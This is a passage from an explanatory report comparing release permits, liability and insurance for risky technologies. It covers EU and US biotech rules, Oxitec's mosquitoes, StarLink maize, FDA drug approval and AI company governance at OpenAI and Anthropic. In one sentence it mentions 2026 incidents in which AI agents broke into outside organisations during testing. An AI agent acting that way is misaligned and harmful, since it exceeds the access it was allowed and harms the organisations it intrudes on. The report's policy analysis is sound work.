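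As under Canada's pathogen law, the applicant gives the first account of the danger. The directive limits the problems this can cause in two ways. The authority should consent only once it is satisfied that the release will be safe, so it should withhold consent if it has doubts. The company also can't keep the environmental risk assessment confidential, so critics can read it.

Consent to sell lasts at most ten years. The company must monitor the product for unforeseen effects during that time and submit the results to renew its consent. If anyone discovers a new risk, the company must act at once and tell the authority, which can then start a procedure to change or end the consent. A member state with new evidence can also ban the product on its own territory while the EU decides. For a field trial, the national authority can simply order the company to stop.

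Few engineered crops are approved for growing in the EU. For many years farmers there have grown only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810. National governments that distrust engineered crops have often opposed others, even when the scientific advice was favourable.

Many gene-edited plants will soon be exempt from most of this process. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) covers plants made with "new genomic techniques". Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, describes it as a move to judging plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by how they were made. Category 1 plants have changes that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding (Lithuania's Ministry of Environment, *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*, 2026), and regulators will treat them much like ordinary crops. Category 2 plants have more complex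 changes and will still need authorisation, traceability and labels (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only two years later, so the old procedure still governs both categories.

The EU may also loosen the rules for engineered micro-organisms. Applied Microbiology International, a scientific society, describes a proposal to make consents to sell them permanent. Authorities could still act on new evidence, but a company would no longer have to submit monitoring results to keep its consent.

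### Three American agencies

In the United States, three agencies regulate engineered organisms under the Coordinated Framework of 1986, which the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology* outlines. No single law covers these organisms, and the agencies mostly use laws that Congress wrote for other products.

| Agency | What triggers its review | What the company needs |
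|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | The organism might be a plant pest | Notification or permit for a field trial; a successful petition before unrestricted sale |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | The organism works as a pesticide, or is a new microbe for certain commercial uses | For a pesticide, an experimental use permit and then registration |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The product is a food, animal feed or drug | Approval for a drug; usually a voluntary consultation for food from an engineered crop |

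Insect-resistant maize can involve all three agencies, while some products involve none. In 2016 the Department of Agriculture decided that a gene-edited mushroom that browns more slowly did not need a permit from the department because it contained no genetic material from a plant pest.

In 2020 the department adopted the SECURE rule, under which it exempted more plants and no longer assessed every new engineered variety. A federal court in California struck the rule down on 2 December 2024. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) went back to the older rules and restarted their procedures one at a time between January and March 2025 (APHIS, *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*). Permits and decisions from before the ruling stayed valid.

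Under the restored rules, a company must apply for a permit at least 120 days before a release, or give 30 days' notice if the release qualifies for the simpler procedure, according to PolicyRisk's *Court Ruling Sends Gene-Engineered Organism Rules Back in Time*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that these rules still applied and that the department planned to issue an interim final rule, "Regaining Lost Efficiencies for Products of Biotechnology", in 2026.

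If a company's petition succeeds, the department's biotechnology rules no longer apply to its crop. Unlike Europe's ten-year consent, the American petition doesn't give regulators a regular chance to review the crop again.

### Oxitec's mosquitoes in Florida

Oxitec, a British company now called Flyttr, engineers males of *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue, to carry a gene that kills their female offspring. Only females bite, so the number of biting mosquitoes should fall if the company keeps releasing enough males.

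Oxitec submitted data on its engineered mosquito to American regulators in 2010, according to Rosen's *Mosquitoes are a choice* (2026). The FDA approved a small trial in 2016, but the next year it gave the EPA responsibility for mosquitoes engineered to act as pesticides, as Olena reported in *GM Mosquitoes Closer to Release in U.S*. Oxitec then replaced its mosquito with a newer strain and applied again in 2019, asking to release up to 20,000 males per acre per week (EPA, 2019).

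Local opposition had started years earlier. Key West's city commission objected in 2012. Residents of Key Haven, the proposed site, voted against the release in a non-binding referendum in 2016, but the surrounding county voted for it. Officials moved the trial elsewhere in the Keys, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. When the EPA asked for comments on the new application, 31,174 people opposed it and 56 supported it (The Center Square, 2020). People who write to a regulator aren't a random sample, and the county's vote suggests local opinion was much more evenly divided.

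The EPA had to find that the trial would cause no unreasonable adverse effects on people or the environment. It examined whether the mosquitoes could harm endangered species or the birds, bats and fish that might eat them, and whether predators depended on *Aedes aegypti* for food. Oxitec said the assessment included more than 70 scientific and technical documents.

The most interesting conditions concern the antibiotic tetracycline. Oxitec uses it in the laboratory to switch the lethal gene off, so females might survive in the wild if their water contained enough of it. The conditions that EPA (2022) describes follow from this particular way of failing:

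- Oxitec could not release mosquitoes within 500 metres of sewage works, livestock facilities or certain fruit crops, where tetracycline might be present.
- It had to sample the local mosquitoes every week for surviving engineered females.
- If it found one, it had to stop all releases and spray the area with insecticide.
- The EPA could cancel the permit at any time.

After the trial, Oxitec also had to keep monitoring until it had found none of its mosquitoes for at least ten weeks in a row, according to EPA's *Emerging Mosquito Control Technologies*. The permit is well designed because it identifies the most likely failure and specifies in advance how the company must respond. It also helps that the organism can't persist for long, because the gene disappears from the wild population once releases stop.

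The EPA issued the permit on 30 April 2020, for 6,600 acres in Florida and Texas. Florida's agriculture department also approved the trial, and on 18 August the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District voted four to one to proceed. Oxitec began releases in April 2021 and released nearly five million mosquitoes in seven months, according to *The Mosquito Man Was Right* (Adalja, 2026). By March 2022 Oxitec had found no engineered females in its monitoring and had reported no adverse effects. The EPA extended the permit to April 2024 and added sites in California.

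The district and the company ran three seasons in the Keys and reported that the releases can reduce the local mosquito population. Oxitec then applied to sell the mosquitoes nationwide. In December 2024 the Center for Food Safety (2024) and 15 other groups asked the EPA to refuse. They complained that nobody had published data from the extended trial, that the company had pulled out of a planned release in California, and that results from the Keys might not hold elsewhere. Infobae's *Así buscan frenar el dengue en Florida sin insecticidas* (2026) likewise reported that the company publishes only selected data. In September 2026 Rosen described the technology as still in "regulatory limbo".

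Rosen and Adalja both think the delay in approval has left Americans exposed to a disease they could largely prevent. Three Florida counties declared emergencies over locally acquired dengue in September 2026. But the results Oxitec cites, including a fall of up to 96% in *Aedes aegypti* in Brazilian neighbourhoods, are for mosquito numbers, not illness, so it's hard to know how many infections an earlier approval would have prevented.

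Weighing evidence also accounted for little of the delay before the trial. Less than eight months passed between the EPA's notice of the 2019 application and the permit. Most of the other nine years or so was taken up by deciding which agency was in charge, local politics and Oxitec's change of strain. A country that wants to avoid this kind of delay should decide early which agency issues release permits.

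### StarLink maize

StarLink was an insect-resistant maize that produced a protein called Cry9C. The protein survived heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestion tests, both signs that it might be a food allergen. In 1998 the EPA therefore let the company that became Aventis CropScience sell StarLink for animal feed and industrial use, but not for human food.

The condition depended on the company keeping one kind of maize apart from all the others. Aventis had to make sure farmers planted buffer strips and sent the harvest to the right buyers. But maize pollen travels on the wind, grain elevators mix the crops of many farms, and some farmers said nobody had told them about the restriction.

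In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that laboratory testing it had paid for had found StarLink DNA in taco shells from a supermarket. Neither Aventis nor the regulator had discovered the breach. Kraft recalled the shells, and other companies recalled hundreds more products, even though farmers had planted StarLink on less than 0.5% of American maize land.

The CDC tested the blood of people who believed they had reacted to the maize and found no evidence that Cry9C was responsible. So StarLink may have injured nobody, but Aventis still gave up its registration and paid to buy back the crop. Aventis and a seed company also settled for about $110m with farmers who had not grown StarLink. The government spent millions of dollars buying contaminated seed.

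Economists disagree about how much other maize farmers lost as buyers, including importers in Japan, became wary. Carter and Smith (2007), in *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare*, found that the episode lowered American maize prices by nearly 7% for at least a year, which would amount to more than $1bn on a crop worth about $18bn. Schmitz, Schmitz and Moss (2005), in *The Economic Impact of StarLink Corn*, put the loss between $26m and $288m. By most of these estimates, the settlement covered only part of the farmers' losses, although livestock farmers and others who buy maize gained from the lower price.

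The EPA had a reasonable worry about the product and wrote a condition that addressed it, but failed to ask whether anyone could comply. Afterwards it stopped approving crops for feed alone, on the sensible assumption that anything in the feed supply will end up in food.

### Drug approval

Drug approval is the strictest release permit in wide use, and some proposals for regulating AI are modeled on the FDA. Congress tightened the rules after two disasters. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required proof that drugs work.

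A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then asks the FDA for permission to give it to people. Phase 1 mainly tests for dangerous side effects, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Jesse Gelsinger's trial was at this stage. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose, in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in several hundred to several thousand people. FDA staff then review the results, often reanalysing the raw data. Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market.

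The company has the burden of proof throughout. If the trials are inconclusive, it can't sell the drug, and the FDA doesn't have to show that the drug is harmful.

Bringing a new drug to market is very expensive. *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimated an average cost of $2.6bn per approved drug, including spending on failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. It relied on confidential figures from drug companies. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) used public records and got a median of about $1bn. Both figures include more than the cost of regulation, since companies would run some of the trials anyway to convince doctors and insurers.

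Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known argument that the 1962 law did more harm than good. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and Peltzman found little sign that the remaining ones were better. But the number also fell in Britain, which had not passed the same law, so the law probably explains only part of the drop.

The evidence on delay is better, because in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in exchange for meeting deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe took away at most 56,000. These estimates strongly support reviewing evidence quickly, but they don't show that the FDA should require less of it. The deadlines may also have made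 some approvals less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data.

The FDA's 2017 report *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* describes 22 products that looked promising in phase 2. In phase 3, most of them didn't work, and some were unsafe. Because the FDA chose the cases, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but they do show that a seller and its scientists can honestly believe in a product that would fail a larger trial.

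### How a permit changes the company's calculation

The invented company with no rivals spent $1.4bn on safety, but society would have wanted it to spend $3.9bn. Suppose the law now forbids it to sell the product until it shows that the residual risk is at most 0.02%.

| | No permit needed | Permit at 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $1.4bn | $3.9bn |
| Residual risk | 0.25% | 0.02% |
| Company's expected cost | $2.4bn | $4.0bn |
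| Society's expected cost | $13.9bn | $4.9bn |

The company must now spend $3.9bn instead of $1.4bn if it wants to sell the product. It will do so if it expects the product to earn more than about $4bn before these costs. With the $8bn product from the earlier example, the company still makes about $4bn, and society now gains from the release instead of losing.

Every company must now provide the same evidence of safety before it can release an organism. A company worth $50bn that would otherwise have spent nothing on safety now has to spend $3.9bn too. So does one that expects to escape blame in court, and one whose managers sincerely believe the risk is tiny, because the regulator's estimate replaces theirs. The main advantage of a permit over the threat of damages is that, like a licence to hold anthrax, it makes the company pay for safety in advance.

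The permit also stops some products that would do more harm than good. It leads the company to abandon a product worth $3bn that would have left society about $11bn worse off on average. But a product worth $4.5bn would still go ahead, even though its expected cost to society is $4.9bn, because the company ignores most of the remaining harm.

All of this assumes that the regulator can measure the risk, which is very hard to do for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that something goes wrong less than once in 5,000 times, you need about 15,000 trials with no failures. A phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients is too small to do that, which is why some side effects appear only after approval. No such trial is possible for a disaster that could happen only once. The regulator has to measure a proxy instead, such as the survival of female mosquitoes or a protein's resistance to digestion,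 and trust that it tracks the real danger.

A company also wants to pass the test, which is slightly different from wanting the product to be safe. If the test measures safety poorly, the company will spend its money on whatever helps it pass.

The regulator must also be independent enough to refuse approval. Fees from drug companies pay for much of the FDA's drug review, and in 2021 the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although nearly all its outside advisers thought the evidence inadequate. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen. Regulators can also be too cautious. The public blames them much more readily for a drug that kills people than for one that arrives two years late, and patients who die during the delay rarely know which drug might have helped them.

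Finally, the permit requirement must apply to every seller. If a rival can sell the same product without a permit, it saves $2.5bn on safety and may take the market, much as a DNA supplier that skips screening can undercut one that screens. The European directive partly addresses this by covering imports, but it can't stop a foreign company from releasing an organism abroad that then spreads across the border.

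### What permits cost

Requiring a permit can block products that society would want. Suppose a product would bring society $10bn in benefits, but the company could collect only $3.5bn of that, as might happen with a vaccine whose buyers are poor. A safe version would bring society a net gain of about $5bn, but the company would lose money on it and give up. Relaxing the safety standard is a bad remedy, and paying the company is a better one. Congress does something similar for drugs that treat rare diseases, with tax credits and seven years of protection from competitors.

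The standard can also be too strict. If the regulator demanded a risk of 0.002% instead of 0.02%, the company would have to spend another $2.3bn to reduce expected harm by $0.9bn. A regulator that can't measure the risk well will find it hard to tell whether its standard is too strict or too lax.

Large companies find the permit process easier. A start-up with an excellent product must raise $3.9bn before it sells anything, and its investors will want a return on every year of waiting. Phillips McDougall, a consultancy, surveyed six large crop companies in 2011 for an industry association and estimated that a new engineered crop trait cost $136m to bring to market, including about $35m for regulatory work. A company with many products can spread these costs and keep permanent staff who know what the regulator wants, whereas a small company has to learn this during its first application. Established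 companies may therefore come to like strict permits. Customers would probably pay more as a result, although a market with fewer, richer companies could also be safer, judging by some of the racing models.

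## Liability and insurance as alternatives to permits

How well a permit works depends on how accurately the regulator estimates the risk. Liability law doesn't require that estimate in advance. The company, which usually knows its product best, decides how much to spend on safety, and if something goes wrong, a court assesses the damage and makes the company pay. This compensates victims, which a permit doesn't do, and gives the company a reason to guard against dangers that no regulator thought to test for.

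The drawback is the judgment-proof problem, in which a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Because of this problem, the hypothetical company took 12.5 times as much risk as society would prefer, even when it was certain to be held liable. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by changing the liability rules, but some changes would narrow it much more than others.

### Strict liability

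Negligence is hard to prove for AI because nobody has settled what proper care means. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American courts don't have to accept an industry's habits as the standard. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of proper care, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues, however, that in practice courts mostly compare a company with the rest of its industry. If so, developers may escape liability for neglecting a precaution when the rest of the industry neglects it too.

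Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American law already applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, and *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) notes that nuclear power may count as one. Because following industry practice is no defense, a developer has a reason to look for precautions its rivals haven't adopted.

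But victims still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. Even if strict liability made the hypothetical company certain to pay, the company would spend no more than $1.4bn on safety.

### Compulsory insurance

Suppose the law also requires the company to buy insurance for the next $600bn of damage. The insurer inspects the company's precautions and charges a premium equal to the payout it expects, so the premium falls as safety improves. The company now saves money by reducing the insurer's expected losses, just as it does by reducing its own, so it acts as if a disaster would cost it $1,000bn. It spends $1bn × ln 10, or about $2.3bn, and the residual risk falls to 0.1%, which is still five times society's preferred level.

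| | Safety spending | Residual risk | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1.4bn | 0.25% | $13.9bn |
| Insurance, fixed premium | $1.4bn | 0.25% | $13.9bn |
| Insurance, premium follows safety | $2.3bn | 0.1% | $7.3bn |
| Permit at 0.02% | $3.9bn | 0.02% | $4.9bn |

The improvement occurs only if the insurer can tell how safe the company is and sets the premium accordingly. With a fixed premium, victims receive more money after a disaster, but the company does no more to prevent one. If the insurer also covered the company's own $400bn at a fixed premium, the company would have no financial reason to spend anything on safety, an effect economists call moral hazard.

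Companies cannot buy a $600bn insurance policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that a company can buy at most about $20bn of cover, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have around $1.1 trillion of spare capital. With $20bn of cover, the hypothetical company would spend only about $50m more on safety, and the residual risk would fall from 0.25% to 0.24%.

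Insurance on this scale can do more for small companies when safety is cheap. Suppose a start-up worth $5bn faces the same 1% risk, but safety costs a tenth as much (k is $0.1bn). Without insurance, it would spend nothing on safety. With $20bn of cover and a premium that falls as its safety improves, it would spend about $92m and cut the risk to 0.4%.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. When a small accident comes from the same kind of failure that could cause a catastrophe, a court would make the developer pay for the actual damage, plus punitive damages that reflect the much larger disaster it risked. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations during testing might be examples of such accidents.

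Suppose there are 50 near misses on average for every disaster, and safety spending makes both rarer in the same proportion. A disaster would cost everyone except the company $4,600bn, so the court would add one-fiftieth of that, $92bn, to the bill for each near miss. The company could afford this. Its expected payments would then match the expected harm to others, so it would spend $3.9bn on safety, the best amount for society.

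Charging for near misses is the only one of the three reforms that could close the whole gap for a company worth $400bn, but it requires many near misses for every disaster. With only five, the court would have to charge $920bn for each one, more than twice what the company is worth. If a disaster came without warning, the court could not charge the company in time. The company would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses, which regulators and other developers most need to hear about.

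The legal obstacles are serious too. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. If a near miss did $10m of damage, punitive damages of $92bn would be 9,200 times as much. A court that kept to single-digit multiples would award less than $100m in punitive damages, which would barely affect the company's decisions.

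### A price for gain-of-function research

In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, researchers at Oxford, proposed a similar approach for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. They wanted whoever runs or funds an experiment to bear its expected cost to the public, for example by accepting liability for accidents and insuring against it. Laboratories would then save money by using a harmless strain when it could answer the same question. A law requiring this insurance would also apply to private companies, unlike conditions on federal grants.

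The price would have to be based on estimates of how often such research causes a pandemic and how many people would die. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of work on a dangerous, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Taking that chance into account, they put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per year of work. Even at $1m per life, that implies an annual charge of $2bn to $1.4 trillion for one laboratory. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the disputed H5N1 projects, replied that such an accident should happen less than once in billions of years, which would reduce the charge to almost nothing.

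Because experts disagree so widely about the risk, an insurer would probably charge a very high premium or refuse cover. That might stop useful research, though a committee that approves the same experiment must also estimate the risk, usually without writing down a number. No government seems to have adopted the proposal. American policy still relies on review and, since July 2026, a funding ban.

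### When insurers make their clients safer

Insurance makes accidents cheaper for the client, but it also gives the insurer a reason to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines which effect is stronger. Cristian Trout, who wrote it, works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not pay for the research.

Insurers have improved safety in several industries. American car insurers tested how well vehicles protect people in crashes long before the government did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Drivers who chose to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored. Insurance also appears to reduce large pollution accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks.

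In other cases, insurers have instead helped clients avoid blame. Cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information about clients' security failures, and insurers that cover employment claims have coached employers more on avoiding lawsuits than on treating staff better. Insurance sometimes makes companies less careful about small, frequent pollution. The big asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure, too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behavior.

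Trout concludes that insurers work hardest at prevention when a single client could cost them a lot. Industry insiders told him that policies above roughly $100m get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers do better at prevention than general ones, and mutuals, which are owned by their customers, do best. Clear and strict liability also helps, because it leaves lawyers less room to lower the payout without preventing harm.

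Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. There are only a few large developers, each could cause enormous losses, and an accident at one would damage the reputation of all of them. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident, and insurers, whose business is estimating risk, could correct them. But insurers have almost no past AI losses to learn from, the technology changes quickly, and the law is unsettled. Some of the worst scenarios also involve criminals misusing a model, and insurers have struggled to prevent deliberate attacks.

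The market is unlikely to provide enough catastrophe cover by itself. Existing policies almost always exclude damage from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and the new AI policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and probably to refuse to cover much more than $500m.

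He therefore wants governments to make the few leading developers buy at least $2bn of cover each, with no exclusions for catastrophes. The developers could not use insurance companies that they own individually, but they could form a mutual together. If they failed to, the government could force insurers to pool the risk. He thinks a broader requirement for about $100m of cover, with exclusions allowed, would achieve little.

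An insurer with a $2bn policy would bear only a tiny share of the losses from a $5,000bn disaster, so, like its client, it has too little financial reason to prevent one. Insurance would have to reduce this risk through inspections, shared safety research and the prevention of moderate accidents that share causes with very large ones. Trout finds that the largest developers are unlikely to be judgment-proof, but his test is whether they could pay $20bn, the limit of commercial insurance. They could still be unable to pay for a catastrophe that costs far more.

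### The nuclear precedent

Governments can step in when insurers refuse to cover an industry. In the early days of nuclear power, no American insurer would cover a plant, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Act as making reactor operators strictly liable and combining private and public insurance, with the federal government as a backstop. In return, the Act capped operators' liability, at $560m from 1959 to 1982, according to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety*.

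Since 1975 all American nuclear operators have also had to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the first layer of insurance. Europe's Paris Convention has layers of cover too: at least €700m from private insurance, then €500m from the national government and €300m from the member states together.

The American system did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, although the plant's owner had liability insurance. Operators then realised that one careless company could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which accepts only INPO members and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself.

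The mutual arrangement probably helped, but it operates alongside a regulator that can revoke a plant's licence. INPO once got a plant owner's two most senior executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Private inspectors had found the problem, but they needed the regulator's power to get it fixed. The nuclear example is therefore better evidence for adding insurance to licensing than for replacing licensing with insurance.

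Kierans and colleagues suggest capping liability to attract AI developers to a certification scheme, though they acknowledge that a cap would not limit the harm itself. Capping a rich company's liability could even be dangerous. If the law capped the invented company's losses at $20bn, even the full 1% risk would cost it only $0.2bn on average, and it would spend nothing on safety. Trout expects a high enough cap to do little damage, because extra liability beyond some point hardly changes how careful companies are. But any cap below $400bn would make this company less careful than it is with no insurance. A cap would therefore have to come with safety requirements that the company can't avoid.

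A nuclear operator that fails to secure its plant properly remains liable for harm that outsiders cause. An equivalent rule would suit AI well. It would make a developer pay when someone steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to hurt people, a risk that customers give developers little reason to prevent.

### Optimistic developers

Liability can also fail when a company can pay for all the damage but underestimates the risk. A company that could cover the full $5,000bn, but believed the risk was 1 in 5,000 before any precautions, would spend nothing on safety. If the true risk was 1%, the risk would stay at 1%.

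*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) analyses this problem with a model of one developer over two periods. The developer's product may harm people who don't use it, and nobody knows at first how badly. The developer can release it to a limited number of users in the first period and learn from the results before deciding whether to release it to everyone in the second.

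If the developer and society agree about the risk, the regulator can charge the developer for whatever harm occurs, and the developer will make the choices that society would want. But if the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay less and releases the technology too readily.

For example, suppose full release brings $10bn of benefits a year, all of which the developer collects. If the product is harmful, it also does $30bn of damage a year to outsiders. Society thinks there is a 50% chance of this, so it expects a net loss of $5bn in the first year. The developer thinks the chance is only 10%. It expects to pay $3bn in damages and keep $7bn, so it releases the product to everyone immediately.

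The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm. But an optimistic developer also expects good test results, so it overvalues testing and wants to test on too many people. To correct this, the regulator would need to know what each developer believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are. A single tax rate can suit the average developer, but some developers would still test on too many people and others on too few.

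Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator can reach the best outcome with two decisions. It first allows full release or restricts the developer to a test with a fixed number of users. After the test, it permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't have to know what the developer believes, because even the most optimistic developer can't exceed the limit. The approach resembles Europe's staged release of organisms. It also works when the developer can't pay for all the harm, a situation in which charging for actual harm fails even if everyone agrees about the risk.

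In the example, a test on 1% of users that showed within a year whether the product was harmless would have an expected cost of only $0.05bn. The product would then be withdrawn if it was harmful and bring society $10bn a year if it was harmless, for an expected gain of $5bn a year.

The paper's comparison is with taxes proportional to sales. Its appendix describes a tax that does as well as the two decisions, but this tax confiscates the developer's revenue if it doesn't serve the right number of users, so it is effectively a permit. The model also assumes that the regulator has the same goals as society. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may capture their regulators, and that harm to outsiders is hard to measure.

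### When nobody can withdraw the product

The model assumes the developer can reverse the first release and the product does no harm once that happens. Guerreiro and colleagues do not work out what happens if these assumptions fail, but the example suggests the outcome depends on which step is irreversible.

The case for deciding in advance is stronger when a company can end a test but can't undo a full release. If the product is reversible, the optimistic developer withdraws it after a year, when it sees a $30bn bill for $10bn of benefits. However large the bill, the developer can't take back open weights or a spreading organism, because it no longer controls them.

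If a test is irreversible, it may not be worth running, whereas in the published model some testing is always worthwhile, however high the risk. An irreversible test on 1% of users could expose everyone, with the same expected loss of $5bn a year as full release, and society would do better without it. The regulator would therefore need evidence from experiments confined to the laboratory or the company's own servers before allowing any outside users.

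## What AI companies have bound themselves to do

The law gives some regulators the power to refuse a release. For frontier AI, most of that power still belongs to the developers, and the leading ones have made public promises about how they will use it. These promises are easy to keep until they require a company to give something up. It then matters who can enforce them and whether the company can rewrite them.

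### OpenAI's path from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Training large models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation.

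In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Legally nobody could overrule the board, but in practice the staff could, and many of them were about to sell shares at a high price. The dispute doesn't seem to have been about a particular safety decision, so it isn't evidence that financial interests overrode caution. But it shows that legal control of a company gives a board little power if the employees can take most of the company's value elsewhere.

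OpenAI later planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The first version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is based and incorporated. The conversion went ahead that October and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company and the power to appoint and remove all its directors.

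The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) mentions concessions on the use of charitable assets, on giving priority to safety and on staying in California. Delaware's conditions were more specific:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
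- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even one that the company's own safety policy would allow.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other Foundation director had to be outside it too.

These terms are strong because the first removes the duty to shareholders from the decisions where it could do most harm, and the second gives somebody other than management the power to refuse. But when the conversion took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that a power to stop is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it. There seems to be no public case of the committee stopping a release that management wanted.

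OpenAI was still a private company in December 2026. In September, Sam Altman ruled out a stock market listing that year because he wanted to put safety and alignment first, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said the company should be ready to list in 2027. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* also describes talks about raising roughly $30bn, which could value the company at more than $1,400bn. Delaying a listing is easier for a company that can raise that much privately.

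### Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. This status alone is a weak restraint. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if the directors fail to balance the company's public purpose against profit, but in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2m worth, whichever is less. Someone who owns no shares can't sue on this ground, even if the company's products harm them.

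Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and that majority could dismiss the chief executive.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold them at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1,100bn, in what was then the largest flotation on record. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders now jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes, and that the trust keeps its right to elect four directors. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100bn, but the public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust.

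An investor who finds Anthropic too cautious can sell the shares but can't vote the managers out. That protects the founders whether they want to delay a product or rush it. Few people regard Mark Zuckerberg's long-held majority of the votes at Meta as a safety measure. The trust is the only part of Anthropic's structure that could restrain the founders. When Anthropic first described it in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived the listing, the founders could block such a change, but they could also join with large investors to make one.

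Anthropic's contracts could restrict it more than its shareholders do. It has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Only about $70bn is due within a year, and the company had well over $200bn in cash after the listing, so it could afford to stop training for several months but not to go several years without growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that capital of this kind is a bet on speed and will prevent the companies from slowing down, which seems too strong a claim for a short pause.

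### What an AI Safety Level triggers

A company's safety policy is supposed to determine the decisions of the people its corporate form puts in charge. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled on the four biosafety levels. An ASL-1 model poses no meaningful risk of catastrophe. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but gives little practical help in causing harm, and an ASL-3 model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse.

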